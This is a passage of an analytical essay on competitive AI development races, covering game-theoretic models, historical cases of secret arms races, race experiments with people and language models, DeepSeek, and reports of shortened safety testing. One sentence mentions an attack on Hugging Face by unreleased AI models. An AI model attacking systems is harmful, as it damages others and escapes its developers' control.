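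The same paper analyses the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord covers safety controls and audits but not the speed of development, and it does not require the companies to publish the audit results. A company could keep all its promises and still race, and its rivals would learn little about its conduct.

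The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know how dangerous the technology is and agree about it. If one firm in the worked example with a hazard of 0.2 believed the hazard was 0.08, it would value racing at 5.56 and pacing at 5, so it would race even if its rival could see everything it did. Real estimates differ by more than this. Gan's baseline, taken from the AI Futures Project, is a 75% probability of catastrophe if companies develop at full speed, while the median AI researcher in surveys gives 5% to 10%. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but developers who disagree this much could be in different cases of Proposition 4. Sharing evidence about the danger might then do more for restraint than sharing evidence about progress.

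Advanced AI systems may also remain risky for as long as they exist, in which case stopping protects firms only from additional risk. *Racing to Ruin* briefly considers this case and finds that a firm then stops only if the hazard is growing at a rate of at least *α*(*r* + *λ*), where *λ* is the current hazard. With *α* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1, a firm facing a hazard of 0.1 stops when the hazard is growing by at least 0.1 per time unit, but a firm facing a hazard of 1 continues until it is growing by at least 0.55. Firms already facing a severe danger have less to lose by adding to it, and this would be true even if they could see their rivals' progress.

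The September model also assumes that profit and risk both begin at deployment, so an unreleased system is harmless. The attack on Hugging Face by unreleased models shows this is wrong. If hidden systems are dangerous before deployment, a side that cheats takes on the risk before it earns anything, which should make cheating less tempting. However, its rival then faces a danger it cannot see or respond to.

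Finally, the firms in both papers care only about profit, so a disaster hurts them only by ending their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but governments may value an AI lead for the power it gives them. In Gan's model of two countries, each values control over the future four times as much as survival without it. A government with those priorities would be more tempted to cheat than a company would, and would need faster and more reliable information about its rival's conduct before agreeing to hold back.

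## What past technology races show about rivals who could not see each other

Long before AI, governments raced against rivals whose progress they could not see. Many of their secret estimates are now public, so historians can compare what one side believed about the other with what the other really had. The comparison supports half of the security-dilemma argument fairly well, because frightened governments often thought a hidden rival had far more than it did. There is much less support for the other half, that governments calm down when they can see a rival clearly. In several of these races, governments kept building after they learned the truth.

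### Racing against a programme that barely existed

Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the American bomb project. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might use it to make a weapon. But in 1942 the German army gave up control of the research, after officials concluded that nobody could finish a bomb in time to affect the war. The remaining work was mostly a small effort to build a reactor.

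Late in 1944, the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies across Europe looking for German scientists and their papers, seized documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not close to one. By then, spending on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had grown to about 0.4% of US GDP. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because the threat of a German bomb, his reason for joining, had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Japan was still fighting, success was near, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

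Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote the remark as evidence that uncertainty about Germany made the United States favour speed over safety. (They describe it as a letter to Roosevelt, who had died in 1945.) The remark is good evidence about how the programme began, but it does not explain how it ended. As an example of a neglected danger, they cite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Calculations made this look improbable, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. That test came in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, so uncertainty about Germany cannot explain why the Americans accepted whatever risk remained.

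The Germans made the opposite mistake and underestimated their rivals. When German physicists held in England heard about Hiroshima, several at first refused to believe it, because they had assumed that the Americans were behind them. Had they known the scale of the Manhattan Project, they might have pressed their own government much harder. American secrecy may therefore have prevented a two-sided race, even though German secrecy was driving the American effort.

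The Soviet biological weapons programme looks even more like a race against nobody. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty that banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, partly in closed cities that most maps left out. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists said they put performance ahead of safety partly because the Americans might catch up. In 1979 (not 1982, as the paper states), anthrax escaped from a laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed scores of people.

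Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the programme who later moved to the United States, has written that he believed in a hidden American programme until December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found none. The visit can't have had much effect on what happened next, because the Soviet Union collapsed that month. President Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992. Western governments still doubted that it had ended, because Russia never opened its military laboratories to them.

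It is hard to tell whether the Soviet leaders were in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. If they feared a hidden American programme, as in the stag hunt, inspections of American laboratories in the 1970s might have removed their reason for having their own. If they wanted to be the only side with a banned weapon, as in the prisoner's dilemma, inspections would only have confirmed that they could be. Alibek's account shows what people inside the Soviet programme believed, but the leaders who funded it may have had other reasons.

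### The missile gap

The best numerical evidence comes from the American panic over Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American officials had few ways to find out what happened next. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) recounts that the United States stopped sending agents into the Soviet Union in 1954 because the KGB had caught most of them, and that its newest maps of some regions dated from Tsarist times. Lack of information had already contributed to a scare about Soviet bombers, during which some American commanders argued for attacking first.

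The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took advantage of this. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and in February 1959 he announced that mass production of ICBMs had begun. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, reports that CIA analysts accepted the announcement as fact that June. It compares the forecasts that US intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

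| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast of Soviet missile numbers for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high, though the analysts who made it were not simply assuming the worst. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts, who had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests since their last meeting, counted only 15 and decided that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort. But everyone assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy large numbers of the missile it was testing. That missile needed enormous support facilities, and crews could not keep it fuelled for long, so Soviet leaders built only a few and waited for a better design. American analysts could see the tests, but they had no view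 of the decision to wait.

American analysts also had trouble learning from what they failed to find. By April 1960 they had examined about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, who headed one of the CIA's branches of missile analysts, estimated that a big programme would need up to half a million construction workers, and so many people should have been hard to miss. However, American spy planes had not covered large parts of the country, where the missing sites could have been, and the Air Force took the lack of evidence to mean only that the search was poor.

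Estimates of the Soviet threat also differed by agency. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list the forecasts each agency had made a year earlier for mid-1961. The Air Force expected 200 missiles, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50. They had broadly the same evidence, although the Air Force kept some of its list of suspected sites to itself for a while. Parkinson and Potter observe that the dissents suited the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force had the most to gain from a large threat because its bombers and missiles would have to answer a Soviet attack. If a lack of information alone had caused the exaggeration, the services should have exaggerated by similar amounts. The lack of information probably mattered as much because it left nobody able to prove the Air Force wrong as because it caused exaggeration directly.

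Satellites settled the argument over the missile gap. The first usable photographs came back in August 1960, and in the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, described the gap as a hoax. By September, US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961, Office of the Historian), though the Air Force still estimated about 50. The agencies also predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, down from 350 to 450 in the earlier forecast, and the true number was 91. Seeing what the Soviet Union had already built also made forecasts of what it would build far more accurate.

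Most of the American ICBM build-up came after the United States learned that it was ahead of the Soviet Union. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had 40 ICBMs in 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had four, and more than 1,000 by 1965. They nevertheless present the build-up as the result of private information, because the United States had believed it was behind.

One reason is that officials had already made commitments. John Kennedy had pressed the issue as a senator, and as president he asked Congress for more missile production in March 1961, six months before the new estimate. The estimate was also only partly reassuring. Its drafters still thought that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practical, and they were now more confident that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range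 of Europe.

Even so, the Americans built far more than they expected to face. A later estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, put the Soviet force at 250 to 350 ICBM launchers by mid-1965. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw the build-up, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He was defending his own decisions, but satellite photographs in 1961 could indeed show only existing launchers, not those the Soviets might decide to build years later.

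Exposing Khrushchev's bluff also affected the Soviet Union. In October 1961 the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced publicly that the United States was well ahead. This calmed Americans about the present, but it also let everybody see that the Soviet Union was behind. A year later the Soviet Union was installing medium-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think one of Khrushchev's motives was to make up for his weakness in long-range ones.

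### The naval scare of 1909

Fifty years earlier, the British had a better view of their rival and still misjudged it. Their planners had assumed that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts, the largest and newest kind of battleship, by the spring of 1912. In late 1908 reports arrived that German shipyards were starting ships ahead of the published timetable. Britain expected to have 18 dreadnoughts by that spring, and the Admiralty, which ran the navy, now feared that Germany would have 17 and perhaps 21. Germany turned out to have ten in the spring of 1912.

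Many historians have treated the 1909 naval scare as an invention meant to win money for the British navy. Seligmann (2010), in *Intelligence information and the 1909 naval scare*, argues that the Admiralty was sincere and that much of its information was accurate. A Berlin newspaper reported in October 1908 that Germany had awarded battleship contracts early, and the British naval attaché confirmed it. When the Germans refused to let the attaché into a shipyard in Danzig, Trevor Dawson of the arms company Vickers went there. The shipyard turned him away too, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw workers laying the keel of a large battleship weeks before the contract was due.

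The Admiralty wrongly inferred that ships begun early would be finished early. Its director of naval intelligence thought that Germany could complete them in little more than two years, but German shipyards took 36 to 40 months. As Seligmann explains, British visitors had seen the excellent shipyards and gun factories but knew little about the German navy's cumbersome procurement system or the late deliveries from the firms that monopolised armour plate. People with a partial view of a rival can overestimate its strength, because new factories are easier to see than delays.

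The Admiralty may have had the innocent explanation from the start. Philip Dumas, the previous attaché, later wrote that in August 1908 he had told the head of the navy, Admiral Fisher, that the yards were starting early to keep their men employed during a slump. A letter Fisher wrote ten days after their conversation supports this. In March 1909 the German naval minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, gave a similar account in parliament. He admitted promising two contracts early to get a better price, but insisted that the ships would not be ready any sooner.

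Tirpitz was right about the ships, but the British did not believe him because he had previously denied ordering any early. "The fact is we must have a large margin against lying!" Fisher wrote. Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908 and ordered eight under the 1909 programme. Tirpitz's admission was true, but it did not calm the British because it mainly proved that he had hidden something.

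Before the scare, however, the British had known far more worrying facts. For several years the attachés had reported that Germany's shipyards and its main gun maker, Krupp, were expanding, and by July 1908 the director of naval intelligence had concluded that Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year. This caused no panic as long as Germany seemed to be keeping to its published timetable. Germany's capacity frightened the British only when they caught Germany departing from that timetable. A published schedule can therefore reassure rivals, but a secret departure from it may do more damage than having no schedule.

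From 1909 Britain and Germany discussed exchanging details of their shipbuilding, partly to prevent another scare, but never did so. By 1912 anyone could count the ten German ships, but Britain's eight extra ones were already built or well advanced, and the two countries kept building against each other until the war.

### When seeing a rival starts a race

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Emery-Xu and colleagues use it as their example of the danger when close rivals can see each other's progress. They argue that President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority and reversed this once the Soviet lead was public. The United States failed to launch a satellite that December and succeeded in January 1958.

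But the launch told Eisenhower little that he did not already know. Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, points out that the administration was aware of Soviet plans and knew that a satellite would probably reach orbit by the end of 1957. The launch surprised the public and the press. If the government changed course because voters were alarmed, Sputnik is better evidence about the effects of publicity than about the effects of learning of a rival's progress. Leaders can keep a narrow gap in proportion when the estimate is private, but may find this much harder when the gap is on every front page. The launch even helped Eisenhower. Muszyński-Sulima notes that Khrushchev had rejected his proposal for mutual inspection flights two years earlier, but that by sending a satellite over the United States without asking, the Soviet Union set a precedent for the American spy satellites that followed.

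Sputnik also makes it hard to separate open races from secret ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues count the space race as public and the missile race as private, yet the same rocket started both scares. Sputnik proved that Soviet rockets were powerful but did not reveal how many missiles were in service. In the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), officials blamed the crisis mainly on the impression that Soviet missile tests and space flights had made on analysts, politicians and the public. The CIA had an interest in excusing its own estimates, but the explanation fits the dates. A visible achievement by a hidden program was probably more alarming than complete secrecy or complete openness would have been.

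The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, is a clearer case of knowledge spurring a race. This time the Americans had underestimated a rival whose progress they could not see. Most American officials had been calm because they expected the test to come years later. Then American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the explosion, and within five months President Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

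### South Africa's hidden bomb

The best-known argument that secrecy prevented a race concerns South Africa, which built its first nuclear bomb in 1979 and had six by 1990, before dismantling them all. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify this as a low-risk secret race between close rivals. South Africa's rivals did not know how far behind they were, so they did not build their own bombs in response. Other governments reacted only moderately because they did not realise how far the programme had gone.

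It is hard to say who would have raced South Africa if they had known about its nuclear weapons programme. Its hostile neighbours could not realistically build a bomb, and the two superpowers, with whom Emery-Xu and colleagues say it had relatively high enmity, already had thousands. Secrecy may have spared South Africa sanctions or an attack, which would be a good reason to hide the programme, but that is different from preventing a race.

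South Africa's nuclear weapons program was not completely secret. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to the country. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert, and South Africa abandoned its planned test after the United States and other governments applied pressure. In the one episode where outsiders got a clear view, it led to more restraint. They could press South Africa because it was much weaker than they were, and neither superpower could have stopped the other's tests that way.

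Emery-Xu and colleagues' fourth example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. They argue that countries such as Argentina and Brazil do not race because everybody can see how far behind they are. This is plausible, but fear of retaliation, which they also mention, could produce the same restraint. Their history illustrates the model but does not test it, because it includes only one example for each combination of how far apart rivals are and what they know about each other, and each outcome has several possible causes.

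### Satellites and war

*Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) is a statistical study of pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010. Armed disputes with high casualties were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was strongest when both had them. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Early and Gartzke add that countries with satellites were less likely to suffer major attacks even after accounting for military and economic power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

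Their explanation is that satellites make surprise attacks difficult. Unlike a human spy, a satellite keeps working after its target knows about it. An attacker therefore knows that its victim will see the preparations, and a country that does not fear a surprise attack has less reason to strike first.

It is hard to be sure that satellites cause peace, because the few countries that launched them early were also rich and powerful. The United States and the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, which give other countries a reason not to attack. Controlling for power only partly solves this problem.

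The study also measures wars, not arms races. The United States and the Soviet Union built most of their long-range missiles while watching each other from space. Satellites could have made their rivalry less dangerous without slowing it, just as two AI developers could keep racing with less risk of disaster. Muszyński-Sulima argues that mutual surveillance calmed the superpowers because it gave each a better idea of the other's strength and would warn it of an attack. His evidence is mainly American, because most of the relevant Russian archives remain closed.

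Russia's invasion of Ukraine soon tested Early and Gartzke's argument. In January 2022, as Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border, they wrote for the political science site Good Authority that Russia could no longer surprise its neighbour and that the scale of the invasion it would need might make President Putin hesitate. He invaded the next month, in full view of satellites. One war does not refute a tendency across sixty years of data, and Ukraine was better prepared than it would have been without the warning. But Early and Gartzke had also written that satellites can show the "what" and not the "why", and many governments that could see the Russian forces still misjudged what Putin meant to do with them.

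### Races that left no trace

The historical cases are a biased sample, because a hidden programme enters the record when somebody exposes it, its government confesses, or the state that ran it collapses. South Africa's president disclosed his country's nuclear bombs in 1993, and Alibek could speak freely about the Soviet biological weapons programme only after he had left Russia. If a government hid a weapon so well that its rivals never suspected it, those rivals held no hearings and wrote no worried estimates, so historians cannot count it as a case in which secrecy prevented a race. Successful secrecy is therefore probably more common than these cases suggest.

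Cases where openness worked can also go unnoticed, because two governments that inspect each other, find nothing alarming and cut their budgets do not produce a crisis for historians to write about. Scares attract attention because they were dramatic and because somebody was wrong, so a collection of famous scares will contain many exaggerated threats whatever the usual effect of secrecy is. Rivals who cannot see each other also guess too low, as when the United States failed to foresee the Soviet bomb in 1949 and German physicists did not believe in 1945 that the Americans had built an atomic bomb.

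A fairer test would start with every pair of rivals that could have raced for a given technology, including those that did not, and record what each knew about the other at the time. Early and Gartzke could do something like this for wars because researchers can easily count satellites and identify wars. For technology races, the most important information is what a government believed about a programme it could not see, and those records are often still in closed archives.

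The missile forecasts suffer less from this problem, because the same American agencies made them before and after they could see their rival. Their forecast for mid-1963 went from about four times too high to roughly right. No similar comparison exists for how many missiles the United States then built, because nobody knows how many it would have built without the satellites.

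## How people and AI developers react to a rival's progress

Researchers could make the comparison that history lacks by running the same race many times, showing some players their rivals' progress, hiding it from others, and counting how often each group cuts corners. The two AI race experiments published in 2026 cover only half of that comparison, because every player could see its rival's progress. They still show how players react to that information, and the conduct of AI developers since 2024 gives some hints about what happens without it.

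### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of online volunteers acted as companies racing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points in every round.

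| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player with more steps won a 100-point prize, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

Only a winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe a third of the time had a 20% chance of losing everything.

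From these rules one can work out what players earn on average if they never change course.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

If the maximum risk is 60%, players who had to pick one course for the whole race would face a stag hunt. Each should choose Safe only if it is at least 68% sure its rival will too.

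Real players could mix Safe and Unsafe choices, which makes Safe play hard to sustain, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race against a rival that always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice raises a player's average earnings from 59 to about 99, even when the maximum risk is 90%. The rival gets 8.6 if it stays Safe, but 54 if it answers with one Unsafe choice and draws level. The race is as decisive as Armstrong and colleagues', and its rules reward players for retaliating.

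### What predicted the risks people took

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two hypotheses. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players' general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Instead, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

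The researchers added the 10% group after the first results surprised them. Its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. One figure caption reverses this result, but the averages and test statistics both show that the 10% group took more risks. This suggests that people respond to differences in risk when they are large enough. But South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in the groups' choices was no longer statistically significant after the analysis adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

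The findings about rivalry are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for patterns after seeing the data. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival choosing Unsafe in the previous round, but the size of the effect depends on the statistical model. The coefficients in the next table measure the change in the log-odds of choosing Unsafe. The last column shows the effect on a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing it.

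| Statistical model | Coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest model with the previous round's moves | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 70% |
| Also allows the effects to interact, and includes the player's first move | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 65% |
| Gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | 57% |

In the last two rows, the coefficient applies to a player who chose Safe in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these figures shows cause and effect. A reckless player may provoke its rival into choosing Unsafe, and the rival's move then seems to predict Unsafe choices the reckless player would have made anyway. Using only the second round would give a cleaner test, because random pairing makes a rival's first move unrelated to the player's own character.

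The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048). The coefficient is −0.238 and not statistically significant if the model leaves out the player's first move, and it is slightly positive in the simplest model. If both players had just chosen Unsafe, the combined coefficients imply that being one step further ahead raised those odds by about 23%.

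Part of this confusion is unavoidable, because choosing Unsafe is how a player gets ahead. The rules also give a trailing player a reason to be reckless. If it expects to lose, Unsafe choices earn it more points each round without risking a setback, since only winners suffer setbacks. In contrast, an accident with a trailing AI developer's system could harm the developer and everyone else.

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency and monitoring as possible ways to reduce the pressure to match a rival's unsafe behaviour. Their experiment cannot test this because every player saw the rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and number of steps after each round. If the effect of the rival's last move is real, players who see unsafe behaviour are more likely to copy it, and hiding the moves would stop this. But hiding them might also make players assume, often correctly, that their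 rivals were behaving unsafely. Players in the 60% group chose Safe only 44% of the time, well short of the 68% trust that the simplified stag hunt requires.

Hiding moves would also stop players from copying a rival's last move, which is one way to discourage unsafe play. The researchers modeled four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that start with Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. When the maximum risk is 90%, the strategy that starts Safe and then copies does best, but it requires seeing the rival's moves. However, the model describes real players only loosely, since its best fit to the data assumes that earnings barely influence which strategy people adopt.

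### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. Three Google Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human players' 56%.

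The AI models also differed in which factors best predicted their choices. When the researchers fitted a statistical model to each population's choices, the rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. The gap in progress carried the most weight for GPT-5-nano, at 44%, and the maximum risk carried the most for two of the Gemini models.

In races with three to five players, changing the prompt could reverse the effect of position. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described its company's executive as fond of gambles, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading.

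Such models probably do not always understand the race. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could reconstruct the current state of the race only 37% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly in only 17% of cases. When the researchers gave Qwen the arithmetic for the current round, its share of Unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%, although the rules had not changed. The seven models in the main comparison may be more competent, but Qwen's results are a reason not to treat their choices as considered strategies.

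The language models were also shown their rivals' moves and progress. Running a version that hides this information would be cheap, but it would only show how particular models respond to particular prompts, which is weak evidence about what executives or officials do.

### Why patent races give a different picture

Experiments on patent races suggest that trailing players do not generally push harder. Trailing players made the least effort in Kassab and Xie's experiment. In Daniel Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment, which tested Harris and Vickers' theory, tied players invested more when nearer the end of the race. Zizzo thought this might only reflect a general tendency, which he could not explain, for players to invest more when they had made more progress.

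Followers may behave differently in these games because the downside of trying to catch up differs. In a patent race, a player pays for extra effort whether or not it wins, so a distant follower has a reason to save its money. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, Unsafe choices bring an immediate gain, and only winners bear the downside. AI developers face both situations, since extra compute costs money whatever the result, while skipping tests saves time immediately and causes trouble only if something goes wrong. A developer that falls behind might therefore spend less on the race and still become less careful.

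Neither experiment gave players a safety choice, and Kassab and Xie's shows only how people respond to a gap they can see.

### An experiment that would settle the point

Fernández Domingos and Han's race game needs three changes to test whether secrecy is safer. A setback should wipe out both players' earnings, as a disaster would. Each player should get a random head start and progress partly by luck, because in the original game anyone who knows a rival's progress can work out how often the rival chose Unsafe. The researchers should also randomly assign pairs to one of four conditions.

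| What players see of the rival | What the condition would test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether players in the dark assume the worst |
| Position only | Whether players take more risks in close races and fewer in lopsided ones, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model |
| Moves only | Whether players hold back more when they can see and answer a rival's conduct |
| Both | Whether good conduct still reassures a player who learns that the race is nearly tied |

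The last condition matters most for AI, since a developer's disclosures often reveal both its conduct and its position. The researchers should also ask players in every condition to guess their rival's next move, because two blind players might both choose Unsafe out of distrust or a desire to win, and their choices alone wouldn't show which.

The main result should be the share of races in each condition that end in a setback, averaged over wide and narrow gaps. Measuring only how players respond to a rival's Unsafe move would miss the races in which visibility kept anyone from making one.

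The test would not have to be very large. The 10% and 60% groups differed by eight percentage points in their Unsafe choices. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, researchers would need about 144 players per condition if partners behaved independently, or about 144 pairs per condition if partners always behaved alike. Four conditions would therefore take between 290 and 580 pairs. If every player earned £7, the maximum in the original experiment, payments to players would total at most about £8,000.

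Even a clear result would have a large caveat, because losing £2 is a poor stand-in for a catastrophe. But it would show whether hiding a rival's progress changes behaviour at all when everything else stays the same, which we can't learn from how AI companies behave.

### The reaction to DeepSeek

In January 2025 American companies discovered that a Chinese rival was closer than many of them had thought. On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and anyone could download it. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, wiping almost $600 billion off its market value. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the new competitor and said OpenAI would bring forward some releases.

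There is little evidence that the race sped up because a rival's position became visible, though it looks that way. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, four days after Altman's remark, but he had already said in December that it would come around the end of January. Microsoft and Meta had announced their large spending plans for the year before the market fell. Altman also had a reason to talk about new releases whatever his plans, since investors and customers were asking whether OpenAI had lost its lead.

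Publicity may have contributed more to the panic over DeepSeek than new information did. DeepSeek had published the surprisingly low cost of training V3, the base model behind R1, in December. The panic came a month later, when DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart. As with Sputnik, most of the information that alarmed other people was already available to specialists.

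Outsiders could not see how many chips DeepSeek had. In its technical report on V3, the company said that the final training run used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a weakened chip made for the Chinese market, and cost about $5.6 million. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which the United States did not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of that generation, but thought that only around 10,000 were H100s and that many of the rest were versions Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules.

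These numbers may not conflict, because DeepSeek's figure covers one training run and the others cover all the chips it could use. But people with a stake in American export controls tended to favour the number that helped their side, much as the US Air Force had the most alarming estimate of Soviet missiles. If DeepSeek had needed only 2,048 chips, a lead in compute seemed to count for little, but if it had 50,000 H100s, chips were getting past the controls. Amodei, who supported export controls, accepted a figure of about 50,000 chips and argued that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important.

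News that DeepSeek was close drove the commercial reaction, while uncertainty about its chips mostly intensified the debate over export controls. Neither reading of the numbers led anyone to propose slowing down. There is also no good evidence that the episode made American developers less careful, rather than just more eager to look fast.

### Code red and shorter tests

OpenAI's "code red" at the end of 2025 is a better documented case of a company changing its plans because of a rival. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, which beat OpenAI's models on many public tests. About two weeks later, according to press reports of an internal memo, Altman declared a code red to improve ChatGPT. He postponed work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

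Altman was reacting to a published product whose strengths anyone could test, so he was responding to information. His reaction fits the view that seeing a close rival intensifies a race, at least if intensity means speed. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives overruled some employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2, but those employees reportedly wanted time to improve the model, not necessarily to run more safety tests. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said the code red had helped with the release but was not why it came out that week.

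Ordinary competition explains much of the episode. A company that sells subscriptions will respond when a competitor's product improves, whether or not it thinks the first to build a far more powerful system will take everything. The postponed projects also mattered more to OpenAI's income than to its research. Altman moved staff between commercial tasks, and nothing in the reports shows that he took them from safety work.

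Reports about testing come closer to showing that developers cut back on safety work. OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had had months to examine GPT-4 but were getting only days with newer models, which its sources blamed on competitive pressure.

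If OpenAI chose its 2024 launch date to upstage Google, it was responding to something it knew, because Google had announced its conference months earlier. But OpenAI could not know what Google would show there. The conference date and the uncertainty about Google's announcements could each have hurried the launch, and the reports don't let us separate their effects.

Shorter tests are also not always weaker. When OpenAI updated its safety rules in April 2025, The Decoder noted the reports of shorter safety reviews and described the new procedures as automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews. Automated tests take less time, and a company that releases several similar models a year may learn less from each new round of testing. But testers with only days may miss a dangerous ability that takes weeks to find. Without knowing what testers found at each stage, outsiders cannot tell how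 much safety OpenAI gave up.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Companies' published safety rules are more direct evidence, because some state what the company will do if it learns certain things about its rivals. Until 2026, Anthropic's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced this with commitments that partly depend on competitors.

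The July text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps these commitments in an appendix. They cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a comparable cost or have doubled the pace of AI progress. Whether Anthropic has promised to delay depends on what it knows.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it has promised |
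|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, while Anthropic has one or is about to | To delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
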